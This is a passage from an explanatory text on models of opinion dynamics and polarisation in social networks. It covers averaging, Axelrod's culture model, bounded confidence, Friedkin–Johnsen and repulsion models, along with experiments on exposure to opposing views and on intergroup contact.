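For more than two groups, Golub and Jackson use a table F, in which the entry in row k and column l is the expected share of group k's ties that lead to group l. They define spectral homophily as the second-largest eigenvalue of this table. An eigenvalue is the factor by which multiplying by the table scales a pattern of numbers whose proportions stay the same.

With two equal groups, the rows of F are (1 − μ, μ) and (μ, 1 − μ). If both groups hold opinion 1, averaging leaves them there, so one eigenvalue is 1. If one group holds 1 and the other −1, averaging turns these into 1 − 2μ and −(1 − 2μ), so the other eigenvalue is 1 − 2μ. Spectral homophily is therefore the share of the disagreement that remains after each round. When there are many groups, it reflects the division among them that takes longest to disappear.

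In the earlier network of ten minority and 90 majority members, the matrix rows are (1/2, 1/2) for the minority and (1/18, 17/18) for the majority, and spectral homophily is 0.44, the same as Coleman's index. More than half of any gap in opinion between the groups closes in the first round, mostly because minority members shift by half the gap, while majority members shift by one eighteenth of it. In the averaging model, a group's influence on the final consensus is proportional to its share of all tie ends, which is one tenth for this minority.

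### When talking makes a vote worse

A population's vote can be correct before people talk to each other, wrong after they have talked for a while, and correct again later. Golub and Jackson show this for a vote in which everyone wants the correct answer and has one piece of evidence, which may be correct or incorrect. Suppose 70% of voters belong to a majority group. If 45% of the majority and 95% of the minority have correct evidence, then 60% of all voters do, and the correct side wins if they vote before talking.

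Now they talk before voting, in a society where the majority has 3% of its ties with the minority instead of the 30% expected by chance, which gives a spectral homophily of 0.9. After one round, the majority's average belief in the correct answer is 0.465, just below one half, so in the model everyone in the majority votes the wrong way. The minority's evidence takes four rounds to bring that average back above one half. If the majority had 15% of its ties with the minority, it would vote correctly after the first round.

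In this example, talk is harmful only because each group pools its own evidence faster than it hears the other group's. If the groups had started with equally good evidence, homophily would have done no harm.

### If averaging ends in agreement, why does disagreement last?

In the averaging model, any lasting connection between the groups eventually leads to consensus, except in the special case where they swap opinions endlessly. If only one tie in a thousand links the groups, consensus takes longer but still comes. Yet Golub and Jackson open with a disagreement that persisted in American polls, over whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction just before the 2003 invasion. In October 2004, 47% of Republicans and 9% of Democrats believed that it had. Sixteen months later, the figures were 41% and 7%.

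The gap fell from 38 points to 34. If these percentages are treated as average beliefs and a round of averaging took a month, the mixing share would have to be about 0.35%, meaning that one tie in almost 300 crossed party lines. The model does not specify the length of a round, so it could be longer than a month, but people surely discussed the war more often than that. Something besides a shortage of cross-party ties probably kept the two sides' opinions apart.

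### Axelrod: people too different to influence each other

The political scientist Robert Axelrod asked why differences survive if people grow more alike whenever they interact. His model, described in *The Complexity of Cooperation* (1997), has 100 villages on a ten-by-ten grid. Each village's culture has five features, such as language or dress, and each feature takes one of ten values, called traits, so a culture can be written as five digits.

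At each step, the computer picks a village and one of its neighbours at random. The probability that they interact equals the share of features on which they agree. If they interact, the village copies one of the neighbour's traits that differs from its own. For example, a village with culture 82330 has a neighbour with 67730. They agree on the last two digits, so the chance that they interact is 40%. If they do, and the village copies its neighbour's first digit, it becomes 62330 and the chance that they interact again rises to 60%.

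The process stops when every pair of neighbours is either identical or different in every feature. In 100 runs, the median number of cultural regions at the end was three. A single culture took over in 14% of runs, and more than six regions survived in 10%. Influence always made neighbours more alike, but regions with nothing left in common could no longer influence each other.

Axelrod varied the conditions, with some surprising results. When he used 15 traits per feature instead of ten, the average number of regions rose from 3.2 to 20. When he kept ten traits but used ten features instead of five, it fell to one. With more features, two neighbours are more likely to have something in common to start from. By simple probability, random neighbours agree on at least one feature 41% of the time with five features and ten traits, 29% with five features and 15 traits, and 65% with ten features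 and ten traits.

Wider contact also reduced diversity. Across nine kinds of culture, an average of 3.4 regions survived when villages had four neighbours, 2.5 when they had eight and 1.5 when they had twelve. Larger territories sometimes preserved fewer cultures. With five features and 15 traits, the number of regions peaked at about 23 on a 12-by-12 grid and fell to about two on a 100-by-100 grid.

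In *Aligning Simulation Models* (1996), Axtell, Axelrod and colleagues reproduced the model's main results in a separately written simulation. In *Nonequilibrium phase transition in a model for social influence*, Castellano, Marsili and Vespignani found that the model switches from an ordered state to a fragmented one as the initial variety of traits increases.

This explanation of lasting diversity is fragile, however. Flache and Macy (2011) note in *Local Convergence and Global Diversity* that the diversity collapses once traits occasionally change at random. A random change can give two completely different neighbours a trait in common, which lets them interact again and merge. This is a serious weakness because real people pick up habits from many places. Their modified model lets several neighbours influence a person together, which makes diversity much more robust because a lone deviation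 tends to disappear before it can connect two cultures. Flache and Macy conclude that groups may stay distinct by discouraging experiments.

### Bounded confidence: listening only to similar opinions

Bounded-confidence models apply a similar idea to opinions on a scale. People average only the opinions within some distance ε of their own. In the two-group model, if everyone in A holds 0.2, everyone in B holds 0.8 and ε is 0.35, no amount of mixing will bring them together. If ε were 0.6 or more, the gap would shrink by the factor 1 − 2μ as before.

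A few moderates can change the outcome. Suppose nine people hold an opinion of 0.2, nine hold 0.8 and one holds 0.5, and everyone hears everyone, including themselves. In the version that Rainer Hegselmann and Ulrich Krause published in 2002, everyone updates at once. The moderate is close enough to both camps to influence them, and moves each a tenth of the remaining distance towards 0.5 in every round. After six rounds the camps are close enough to influence each other, and in the next round everyone agrees on 0.5.

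But if the moderate starts at 0.4, the camp at 0.8 is out of reach, so the moderate joins the other camp and the split is permanent. The outcome in such a case depends on whether anyone holds an opinion close enough to both camps, which a count of cross-group ties does not measure.

Starnini and colleagues class bounded confidence among models of fragmentation, in which opinions settle into separate clusters, and treat polarisation separately. The clusters can be far apart, but averaging alone never moves anyone beyond the most extreme opinion held at the start. A model needs another mechanism to do that, such as repulsion from people one disagrees with. The cut-off at ε is also unrealistically sharp. If people gave even a little weight to distant opinions, the groups would slowly converge.

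### Friedkin and Johnsen: holding on to a first opinion

Noah Friedkin, whose survey of biologists tested Granovetter's argument about bridges, developed another explanation with Eugene Johnsen. In their model, people keep listening to everyone but never fully give up their initial opinion, perhaps because their interests, upbringing or source of news continue to support it. In each round, a person gives weight s to that initial opinion and 1 − s to the average opinion of their contacts.

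For two equal groups with an initial gap of g₀, the gap follows

gₜ₊₁ = s g₀ + (1 − s)(1 − 2μ) gₜ.

It stops changing when gₜ₊₁ equals gₜ. Solving for that value gives the share of the original gap that remains for good:

s / (1 − (1 − s)(1 − 2μ)).

| Weight on first opinion, s | μ = 0.05 | μ = 0.25 | μ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.33 | 0.2 |
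| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.5 |

A small attachment to first opinions is enough to preserve a large gap when few ties cross between groups. With s = 0.05 and μ = 0.05, a third of the disagreement remains even though people give 95% of the weight to others in every round. The gap persists because first opinions pull people back in every round, while only a twentieth of their contacts are in the other group.

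Opinions also settle sooner than in pure averaging. With s = 0.2 and μ = 0.05, the gap comes within about 1% of its final value in roughly 14 rounds, while pure averaging takes 44 to reach full consensus. A poll taken after that would show a stable disagreement between groups that still talked to and influenced each other. This fits the Iraq polls better than a tiny mixing share does, though two polls are not enough to confirm it.

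The three explanations imply different effects of adding cross-group ties. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, more ties always narrow the gap in opinion but don't close it. In Axelrod's model and under bounded confidence, more ties may have no effect if the groups are already too far apart, and may bring full agreement otherwise.

### Opinions that travel with posts

On social media, people see a contact's opinion only when that contact shares something, not in every round. *From Content Sharing to Opinion Shaping* (Biondi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026) combines the Friedkin–Johnsen model with the spread of posts. A post starts with one person and reaches all of that person's contacts. Each recipient moves a little towards the opinions of those who shared it, then reshares it with probability θ. The post itself carries no opinion, so only the sharers' opinions influence recipients.

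Biondi and colleagues tested this on a simulated network of 100 people in two communities, where the chance of a tie was 0.3 within a community and 0.01 between them. They sent out posts from 15 randomly chosen people and compared the resulting opinions with those in the ordinary Friedkin–Johnsen model. When the communities began at opposite extremes, the posts left them further apart. Most people were deep inside their own community and hardly moved, while those with ties to the other community moved most. Neutral people placed between two extreme communities also did less to bring them together than in the ordinary model.

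Part of this difference may come from how long each process ran. The ordinary model's results are the final state after unlimited rounds, whereas the others come after only 15 posts. Each post changed opinions slightly and, at θ = 0.1, probably reached few people. The ordinary model also keeps such communities well apart. If they are equal in size, about 3% of ties cross between them, and the formula above leaves 91% of the gap when s = 0.4, one of the settings used. Biondi and colleagues report that in their earlier work the model predicted opinions well on real Twitter data, which supports it better than the comparison between the two simulations does.

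### What groups lose by agreeing too soon

Convergence is useful when people are pooling evidence about a single quantity. Golub and Jackson note that averaging opinions leads a large society to the right answer in the long run if nobody has too much influence. But when people are searching for the best solution to a difficult problem, agreement can end the search before anyone finds it.

In 2007, David Lazer and Allan Friedman simulated a network of 100 problem solvers. Each had a solution consisting of 20 yes-or-no choices, and the value of each choice depended on five others. Improving such a solution one choice at a time often leads to a dead end, where any single change makes it worse but changing several at once would make it better. In each round, each solver looked at their contacts' solutions and copied the best one if it beat their own. Otherwise, they tried changing one choice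 in their own solution.

Networks that spread solutions quickly did better at first but worse in the long run, because everyone soon copied the best early solution and stopped working on alternatives that had started out worse but could have ended up better. In sparsely connected networks, good solutions took longer to spread, so people explored more alternatives before settling on one. Over intermediate periods, moderately connected networks did best.

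Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd found a similar effect in people in 2016. Groups of six played a computer game in which they combined ingredients to develop a remedy for a virus. Players could improve the remedy along two separate lines, and the best remedies required products from both. In some groups everyone could learn from everyone else, while others were split into subgroups with limited contact. The fully connected groups copied their most successful members and lost most of their variety. The partly connected groups kept more of it, and some developed complex remedies that no fully connected group produced.

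In the two-group model, if A and B each settle at random on one of two lines, together they have both lines half of the time. If everyone copies whichever line is ahead early on, they never have both. The groups still need contact later to combine what they have found. Derex and Boyd designed their game to require such a combination, so it shows that partial separation can help, but not how often real problems require one.

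Fast networks do better than slow ones under some conditions. If a problem has no dead ends, every improvement leads towards the same best solution, and faster copying gets the group there sooner. Fast copying is also better when a decision is due soon, since fast networks were ahead in the early rounds of Lazer and Friedman's simulation.

The effect of a well-connected network also depends on how people copy each other. In simulations that Daniel Barkoczi and Mirta Galesic published in 2016, well-connected networks did worse than less connected ones when people copied their most successful contact, but better when they copied the most common solution among their contacts. A majority takes time to form, which gives people longer to explore on their own.

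People may also keep exploring when the model predicts they would copy. In 2012 Winter Mason and Duncan Watts reported 256 online experiments in which groups of 16 searched for a solution to a complex problem. They designed the problem to have the features thought to favour slow networks, but the fast networks did better. Mason and Watts traced this to the players' choices about when to copy or explore, which depended partly on the network they were in. Lazer and Friedman's simulated people always copied a better solution when they saw one, and the disadvantage of fast networks depends heavily on that assumption.

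## When contact drives opinions apart

In the models of opinion described so far, contact can't widen the gap between two groups, because nobody moves away from another person's opinion. The sociologists Flache and Macy allowed people to do so in *Why more contact may increase cultural polarization* (2006), and found that wider contact could split a population into two opposed camps.

### The repulsion rule

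Each person holds an opinion between −1 and +1 on one or more issues. The weight of the tie between two people i and j is

wᵢⱼ = 1 − dᵢⱼ,

where dᵢⱼ is the distance between their opinions, averaged over the issues. The weight is 1 if they agree completely and −1 if they are at opposite ends of the scale. At a distance of 1, half the largest possible, it is zero and they ignore each other. People move towards contacts with a positive weight (friends) and away from contacts with a negative one (enemies). If person i has n contacts, the raw change in i's opinion sᵢ on an issue is

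Δsᵢ = (1/2n) Σⱼ wᵢⱼ (sⱼ − sᵢ).

To keep opinions on the scale, the model shrinks this change as a person nears the end they are moving towards. The new opinion is

sᵢ + Δsᵢ (1 − sᵢ) if Δsᵢ is positive, and

sᵢ + Δsᵢ (1 + sᵢ) if it is negative or zero.

*Corrigendum* (Flache and Macy, 2017) gives the rule in this form. An earlier article printed it incorrectly, making the choice between the two lines depend on which side of the scale a person was on, not on which way the person was moving. The article's simulations used the correct version.

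The table applies the rule to someone who holds 0.2 on a single issue and has one contact.

| Contact's opinion | Distance | Weight | Person's new opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.30 |
| −0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| −0.8 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| −1 | 1.2 | −0.2 | 0.30 |

An enemy at −1 pushes this person upwards exactly as far as a friend at 0.6 pulls them.

In the two-group model, the starting gap now determines the outcome. If everyone in A starts at −0.4 and everyone in B at 0.4, the gap is 0.8, all cross-group ties are friendly, and the groups converge at any mixing share above zero. If they start at −0.6 and 0.6, the gap is 1.2, all cross-group ties are hostile, and the groups move to opposite ends of the scale. More mixing speeds up either outcome.

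### Wider contact on a ring

Flache and Macy started their simulations without such groups. They placed 100 simulated people on a ring and gave each a random opinion on one issue. They measured polarisation as the variance of the differences in opinion between all pairs of people. It is 0 when everyone agrees, about 0.22 when opinions are spread evenly along the scale, and 1 when half the population is at each end.

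When each person had one neighbour on either side and weights could not fall below zero, the population reached consensus, with differences averaging virtually zero across 100 simulations after 10,000 rounds. When negative weights were allowed, polarisation averaged about 0.6 after 5,000 rounds. In one typical simulation, about 90% of people ended up at the two extremes, in roughly equal numbers, and the rest were spread between them.

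Flache and Macy then increased the number of neighbours. Polarisation was again about 0.6 when each person was in contact with 2% of the population, and nearly 1.0 at 10% or more. Beyond that point, only the opinions −1 and +1 remained.

Intermediate opinions can survive on a sparse ring because a person between two friends may feel equal pulls from both sides. Suppose opinions around the ring repeat the sequence −1, −0.6, −0.2, 0.2, 0.6, 1, and each person has one neighbour on each side. The person at 0.6 is pulled equally towards 0.2 and 1, and stays put. The person at 1 has an enemy on the other side, at the −1 that begins the next sequence, and stays at the end of the scale, so a chain of friends links the opposite extremes.

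If everyone has two neighbours on each side, the person at 0.6 also meets people at −0.2 and −1. The pull towards −0.2 is weak (0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16), while the push away from −1 is strong (0.6 × 1.6 = 0.96), so this person moves towards 1. That upsets the balance for the person at 0.2, and the chain starts to break down. The more contacts people have, the more opinions have to be in exactly the right place for those in the middle to stay there, and a random start is unlikely to produce this.

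The result reversed when people had opinions on two issues. Wider contact then reduced polarisation, because fewer pairs disagreed strongly enough on both issues to become enemies. With random opinions, a quarter of pairs start as enemies with one issue and a sixth with two. Most influence is then friendly, and a person with many neighbours is drawn towards the population average. When Flache and Macy also made people respond less to small differences than to large ones, wider contact increased polarisation again, but only until contact reached about 18% of the population. Above about 42%, wider contact reduced polarisation.

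### A few ties between tight clusters

Flache and Macy (2011), in *Small Worlds and Cultural Polarization*, tested a network closer to the one in Granovetter's argument. It started as 20 separate clusters of five people, with everyone in a cluster tied to everyone else in it. They then added an average of about 29 ties between randomly chosen people, so that roughly 13% of all ties crossed between clusters. Each person had opinions on two issues.

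| Average polarisation | Separate clusters | With random ties added |
|---|---|---|
| Without repulsion | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| With repulsion | 0.23 | 0.5 |

Before the ties were added, most clusters had settled on a moderate consensus, as 71 of 100 isolated clusters of this size did in a separate count. The others had split into two extreme factions because some of their members happened to start far apart. Bridges let this extremism spread. Suppose someone at +1 on both issues gains a tie to a moderate in another cluster. If the moderate holds 0.1 on both, the distance is 0.9, and the moderate moves towards the extremist. If the moderate holds −0.1, the distance is 1.1, and the moderate moves towards the opposite extreme. Either way, the moderate leaves the middle and then draws friends along or turns them into enemies. A hostile moderate cannot push the extremist further out or bring them back.

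The ties had the same effect when Flache and Macy added them after 2,000 rounds, by which time opinions in the separate clusters had stopped changing. They also increased polarisation when up to three quarters of the ties within clusters were removed. The added ties increased polarisation at most cluster sizes, but not when the population consisted of two clusters of 50.

Wider contact on the ring had reduced polarisation when people held opinions on two issues, as they did in this network. The results probably differ because of how contact grew. People on the ring gained many neighbours, whose average opinion was close to that of the whole population. In the clustered network most people gained one contact or none, so a single extremist could strongly influence a moderate.

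### Opposing a group whatever it thinks

In Flache and Macy's model, dislike comes only from differences of opinion. Szwabiński and Weron (2019), in *Impact of independence on polarization of opinions*, instead assume two groups that oppose each other on principle. Each person has a yes-or-no opinion and consults four random contacts. A contact from the person's own group counts in favour of the contact's opinion, and one from the other group counts against it. The person adopts an opinion only if all four count towards it.

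In simulations of two groups of 100 people that started with the same opinion, the groups kept it if there were few cross-group ties and took opposite sides if there were many. The change came at a mixing share of about 0.29, well below random mixing. If people ignored everyone else 10% of the time and chose at random whether to switch opinions, the change came at about 0.16, because the random switching weakened agreement within each group. With much more random switching, neither group held a consistent opinion.

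In Szwabiński and Weron's model, unlike Flache and Macy's, the amount of mixing determines whether the groups split. Szwabiński and Weron suggest that online filter bubbles might therefore help hostile groups agree. That conclusion depends on the model's assumption that people adopt the opposite of whatever the other group thinks.

### Do people move away from those they dislike?

Flache, Károly Takács and Michael Mäs tested the premise of repulsion in two laboratory experiments, reported in *Discrepancy and Disliking Do Not Induce Negative Opinion Shifts* (2016). In the first, 89 sociology students at the University of Groningen rated their opinions on a scale from 0 to 100. They then saw another person's opinion on one of the issues and answered again. They repeated this with new people and issues, for a total of 617 exchanges.

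On average, the students moved towards the other person, and they moved further the more they had disagreed. The fitted curve gives a shift of about 2 points towards someone 20 points away and about 17 points towards someone 80 points away. Flache and Macy's rule predicts the opposite for large differences. Under that rule, someone at 10 whose only contact was at 90 would move about 5 points further away. Most of the students' shifts away were among those who already nearly agreed with the other person and so had little room to move closer.

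The second experiment tried to create dislike directly. It had 100 students and 850 interactions between real partners, who also exchanged written arguments. In 470 of these interactions, students could learn beforehand that their partner had betrayed them in a game, sent them an insulting message or studied a different subject. The table compares opinions before and after the whole exchange.

| Change of opinion | Ordinary partner | Partner made less likeable |
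|---|---|---|
| Towards the partner | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| None | 38.2% | 36.8% |
| Away from the partner | 7.6% | 9.4% |

The difference in movement away from the partner's opinion could easily have been due to chance. Disagreement did reduce liking. For ordinary partners 80 points apart, the fitted line puts liking at about 45 out of 100, slightly below neutral. But this dislike did not lead students to move away.

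The attempt to create dislike only partly succeeded. Even in that condition, students gave their partners an average rating of 56.6 after seeing their opinions, compared with 60.2 for ordinary partners, and only 26% of ratings fell below the midpoint. The experiment is therefore better evidence about mild dislike than about hatred. Takács and colleagues reply that the setting was strong enough to influence students, since about half moved towards their partner. They also acknowledge that students may have assumed their partners were similar to them, and that anonymous contact by computer may have dampened the emotions that drive people apart.

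Another objection is that the design deliberately left out group identity. People may react against an opinion because it comes from the other party, not because it is far from their own. Earlier experiments seemed to show this, but participants in some of them saw extreme opinions from their own group alongside opposing ones from the other, so they may have been following their own side instead of rejecting the other. In one field experiment, however, Republicans became more conservative after following a liberal Twitter bot.

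The objection does not defend Flache and Macy's model against these experiments, because the people in the model have no group identity either. In the model, a large enough difference of opinion is sufficient to drive two people apart, and the experiments are good evidence against that. They do not test Szwabiński and Weron's assumption that people oppose a group as such.

### Chance, starting opinions and misunderstanding

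Even if repulsion is real, it does not always produce polarisation. Turner and Smaldino (2018), in *Paths to Polarization*, reran the 2011 model 100 times for each setting and confirmed that long-range ties increase polarisation on average, but the results varied widely. They also ran the model 100 times from each of two starting arrangements on the clustered network, without long-range ties. Final polarisation averaged 0.29 from the less polarised start and 0.66 from the more polarised one, with considerable variation around both averages. Runs from the same start differed only in the random order in which people updated their opinions, so the variation around each average came from that order alone.

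Polarisation also depended on some people being extreme at the start. When all initial opinions lay within about 0.75 of the midpoint, average polarisation was close to zero. If all opinions start within 0.5 of the midpoint, no two people can be more than 1 apart, so there are no enemies and repulsion never begins.

Turner and Smaldino then added random errors to what people understood of each other's opinions. In populations that started out moderate, errors with a standard deviation of 0.08 usually led everyone to the same extreme position. Errors larger than about 0.1 reliably produced opposing camps. Populations that already included extremists polarised with or without errors.

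The effect of errors may come from the misprinted rule, which Turner and Smaldino give in their paper. Suppose someone at 0.9 misjudges others, and the error is equally likely to cause a raw change of 0.1 up or down. Under the misprinted rule they move to 0.91 or 0.89, so errors hardly affect people near the ends, and those who drift there tend to stay. Under the corrected rule they move to 0.91 or 0.71, so errors tend to push people back towards the middle. The finding that misunderstanding alone can make a moderate population extreme therefore needs to be retested with the corrected rule.

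Turner and Smaldino also question the finding that polarisation falls as the number of issues rises. If everyone picks one of the two extremes at random on each of K issues, the polarisation measure averages 1/K. A lower value may therefore mean only that extremists disagree in more varied ways, not that anyone has become more moderate.

### Conversations in groups

In the models above, each contact influences a person separately. Pérez-Martínez, Lamata-Otín and colleagues (2025), in *Social polarization promoted by sparse higher-order interactions*, also let people respond to the average opinion of a group, as they might in a meeting. People in the model drift towards neutrality if left alone. Contacts pull them towards the side the contacts favour, and those with similar opinions have more influence. Even without repulsion, camps form when people hear mostly from their own side.

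In simulations of about 1,900 people with ten individual contacts each, placing each person in an average of three groups of three made polarisation possible at lower levels of homophily. The effect was greatest when groups supplied roughly a fifth of all influence. With so few groups, many people were in no group whose other members leaned the opposite way, so group conversation mostly confirmed what they already thought.

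Polarisation became rarer when people belonged to seven or fifteen groups, because more of them then met at least one group that leaned the other way. A mixed group can be more persuasive than one in which everyone else holds the opposite view, because closer opinions carry more weight in the model. Suppose a person at +1 is in a group with two people at −1 and another at +1. The others' average is −1/3, which still opposes the person's opinion but is closer to it than −1 would be.

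Less polarisation did not make opinions more moderate, however. Influence was so strong in these simulations that a neutral consensus was impossible, and populations that did not split agreed on one extreme. Pérez-Martínez and colleagues did not test the model on real conversations.

### People who move towards their opponents

In *Heterophily as a generative mechanism for self-organized synergistic interdependencies*, Caprioglio and Berthouze (2026) model how heterophilous people affect a polarised population. The model has 20 people, who hold yes-or-no opinions on three issues and have an average of four contacts each. Two contacts are friends if they agree on at least two issues and enemies otherwise. Most people become more like their friends and less like their enemies, but heterophilous people do the opposite. Because the network is fixed, "heterophilous" here describes how people change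 their opinions, not whom they form ties with.

Caprioglio and Berthouze let the population split into two camps and then made some of its members heterophilous. Polarisation stayed at about 0.8 when nobody changed and fell when any share of members did. When half or more changed, it dropped to about 1/3, the value expected if everyone chose their three opinions at random. The camps had therefore broken up into a mix of opinions without reaching agreement.

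This gives some support to the idea that a minority can weaken a division, but the model requires heterophilous people to behave unusually, by being conciliatory towards enemies and contrary towards friends. It does not show what effect people would have if they listened to the other party without turning against their own. The simulation is also very small, and Caprioglio and Berthouze leave comparison with real data to future work.

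### Cutting the ties that cause trouble

Repulsion can continue only while people stay in contact with those they dislike. In practice, they can unfollow an account or stop seeing a friend. If the two groups at −0.6 and 0.6 cut all their hostile ties at once, the gap stays at 1.2 instead of growing to 2. Separation keeps the groups from moving further apart in this case, but it leaves them no way to come closer.

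Cutting ties can also create divisions without any repulsion. *Modeling Misinformation as a Commons Problem* (Malhotra, 2026) simulates people who differ in their taste for unreliable content and gradually imitate their contacts' tastes. Occasionally, someone replaces a contact who has different tastes with a more similar person. People's beliefs about what is credible follow a bounded-confidence rule, so a contact's beliefs never repel anyone.

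Tastes varied most when people changed contacts at an intermediate rate. When they rarely changed contacts, the network stayed mixed and imitation kept making different people more alike. When they changed contacts very often, clusters broke up before imitation could make their members alike and create lasting differences between clusters. At intermediate rates, people had time both to find similar contacts and to be influenced by them. Clusters were looser when people replaced dropped contacts at random, so the clustering depended on people choosing similar contacts as well as on how often they changed them.

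Malhotra measures polarisation here by the variance of tastes, which can be high without two distinct camps. The settings listed for the polarised case include tastes concentrated near 0.2 and 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, so some of the division may have been present from the start. Malhotra did not fit the model to data, and the rewiring rates are probabilities per simulated step, so they cannot be converted into how often real people would have to unfollow one another.

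## What experiments on cross-group exposure found

Averaging models predict that contact narrows disagreement, while repulsion models predict that contact can widen it. Surveys can't easily show which is right, because people with milder views may be more willing to talk to opponents. Experimenters avoid this problem by randomly choosing who gets more contact with the other group. Some have changed the messages people see, others the people they meet, and others the network in which they answer a question.

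### Posts and programmes from the other side

In the best-known of these experiments, some participants moved further from the other side. For *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization* (2018), Bail, Argyle and colleagues surveyed 901 Democrats and 751 Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week. A week later, they offered randomly selected respondents $11 to follow an automated account for a month, without saying what it would post. The account reposted 24 messages a day from politicians, commentators, media and campaign groups on the opposing side. About 65% of the Democrats and 57% of the Republicans who received the offer accepted.

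After the month, Republicans who had received the offer were 0.12 points more conservative on a seven-point scale of policy views than those who had not. Democrats became 0.02 points more liberal, a shift too small to distinguish from chance. Bail and colleagues had predicted that any backlash would be stronger among conservatives, but a rough calculation from their figures suggests that the difference between the two parties' shifts is only borderline significant.

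They also report an effect of 0.60 points for the Republicans who followed the account most attentively, meaning those who correctly answered every weekly question about its posts. They calculate this by attributing the whole overall difference of about 0.12 points to the people who complied, so a stricter definition of compliance automatically gives a larger figure. The 0.60 is therefore not separate evidence that more exposure had more effect. The overall difference is the safer number, at 2% of the length of the scale.

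Bail and colleagues could not identify why the Republicans moved. Repulsion is one possible explanation, but if distance between views were enough to drive people away, Democrats with distant views should have moved too. The account reposted prominent people, who are more polarised than ordinary voters, so Republicans may have been reacting against elites. They may also have been reacting to seeing more politics of any kind, or more posts by women and ethnic minorities.

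A gentler treatment on Facebook had the opposite effect, though on feelings rather than opinions. In *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, Levy (2021) recruited 37,494 American users in early 2018. Some were offered subscriptions to up to four large liberal news outlets, such as the *New York Times*, others to up to four large conservative ones, such as Fox News, and the rest got no offer. Levy didn't pay anyone to subscribe, but about half of those with an offer subscribed to at least one outlet. People then visited the outlets' websites more often, even when the outlets didn't match their own views.

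Two months later, 17,635 people answered a second survey that asked how warmly they felt towards each party on a scale from 0 to 100. The gap in warmth between people's own party and the other party was 0.58 degrees smaller among those offered opposing outlets than among those offered outlets from their own side. For people who subscribed because of the offer, Levy estimates a difference of 0.96 degrees. On a broader index of affective polarisation, the two effects were 0.03 and 0.06 standard deviations. The gap in warmth grew by 3.8 to 10.5 degrees among Americans from 1996 to 2016, depending on the sample, so the effect is small by comparison. The outlets' slant had no measurable effect on political opinions.

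This result fits badly with Flache and Macy's repulsion model, in which people come to like the other side better only after opinions move closer.

In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) worked with Facebook's owner, Meta, to experiment directly on the feeds of 23,377 consenting users. For three months around the 2020 presidential election, half of them saw fewer posts from friends, pages and groups that shared their political leaning. Such posts made up 36.2% of their feeds, compared with 53.7% for the other half. None of the eight main measures of attitudes, which included affective polarisation, ideological extremity and belief in false claims, changed detectably. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on each measure.

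That bound would not rule out an effect as small as Levy's. However, Nyhan and colleagues also calculated that they could have detected an effect of 0.019 standard deviations on affective polarisation among the participants, so the difference between the two studies may be real. The treatments also differed. In Nyhan and colleagues' experiment, posts from opposing sources rose only from 20.7% to 27.9% of the feed, because sources with no clear leaning filled more of the space. People in the unchanged group saw an average of 267 posts a day and those in the changed group saw 255, so the changed group saw about 16 more posts a day from the other side. Only about 7% of what a typical Facebook user sees is political. If that also held for these posts, people saw roughly one more political post a day from the other side, compared with the 24 messages a day in Bail and colleagues' experiment.

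Television can provide much more exposure. For *Consuming Cross-cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, Broockman and Kalla (2025) paid regular viewers of Fox News, a conservative American channel, to watch its more liberal rival CNN for four weeks in September 2020. According to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel*, 304 viewers received $15 an hour and watched an average of 5.8 hours a week, while another 459 kept to their usual habits. The paid viewers also had to pass quizzes about the programmes, and answered an average of 12.4 of 15 questions correctly.

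In an interview with Picot in *Priority Theme Spotlight*, Broockman and Kalla said that, compared with the control group, the paid viewers were less likely to think Democrats were trying to steal the election with fraudulent postal votes, and gave more importance to Covid-19 than to the harm done by racial protests. The viewers also rated Donald Trump about 3 points lower on a feeling thermometer, but the experiment had no visible effect on how they voted.

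Broockman and Kalla trace much of this to each channel leaving out facts that are awkward for its own side. Fox viewers who watched CNN heard about Trump's failures over Covid-19 and became more likely to doubt that Fox would report it if he did something bad. This result fits Granovetter's argument that ties outside one's circle bring news the circle lacks. It fits less well with bounded confidence, in which people ignore anyone whose views are too far from their own, because these viewers learned from CNN even though they were overwhelmingly pro-Trump, disliked the channel, and did not come to see it more favorably.

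But the participants had to be paid to watch CNN. Broockman said at an event covered by PolitiFact that partisan media have power partly because their consumers "don't want to watch alternatives". The sample also included only people willing to watch CNN for money, so it probably excluded the most hostile viewers.

CNN moved its viewers slightly towards the other side, while the Twitter account moved Republicans slightly away from it. This may be because reporting moderates people's views and posts by partisans harden them, but no experiment here compared the two directly. Work by Erik Peterson and Ali Kagalwala offers some support for this explanation. According to Political Science Now's summary, only stories that contradict people's stereotypes of the opposing media reduce hostility. A feed of party politicians would mostly confirm those stereotypes.

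### Team-mates and opponents

Following an account or watching a channel doesn't give people a relationship with anyone in the other group. Research on such relationships mostly starts from the contact hypothesis, which the psychologist Gordon Allport set out in 1954. He proposed that contact reduces prejudice when people cooperate, meet as equals, share a goal and have the backing of their communities' authorities. Without these conditions, contact can increase prejudice, as earlier studies found when people competed with members of another group or were near them without speaking to them.

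Mousa (2020), in *Building social cohesion between Christians and Muslims through soccer in post-ISIS Iraq*, tested the hypothesis where it was unlikely to hold. Islamic State had driven about 100,000 Christians from the area around Mosul in 2014, and many of them believed that their Muslim neighbours had helped. Forty-two amateur Christian football teams in two cities accepted Mousa's invitation to join two-month leagues. Each team received three extra players, all Muslims for a randomly chosen half of the teams and all Christians for the rest. The Muslim and Christian newcomers were equally skilled and played for about the same amount of time.

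Mousa then compared what the original Christian players did over the following weeks and months.

| Behaviour | Effect of having Muslim team-mates (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Willing to join a mixed team next season | +13 |
| Voted for a Muslim from another team to win a sportsmanship award | +26 |
| Trained with Muslims six months later | +49 |
| Attended a mixed social event | No detectable effect |
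| Used a voucher at a restaurant in mostly Muslim Mosul | No detectable effect |
| Gave survey payment to a neutral charity instead of a Christian one | No detectable effect |

The vote for the award shows that goodwill extended beyond a player's own team-mates to other Muslims in the league. Mousa could not detect any spread to strangers with samples of 183 to 459 players. Players also did not become more comfortable with the idea of Muslim neighbours or less inclined to blame Muslim civilians for Christians' suffering. They did agree more that Iraq's ethnic and religious divisions are arbitrary, and an index of such views rose by 0.43 standard deviations.

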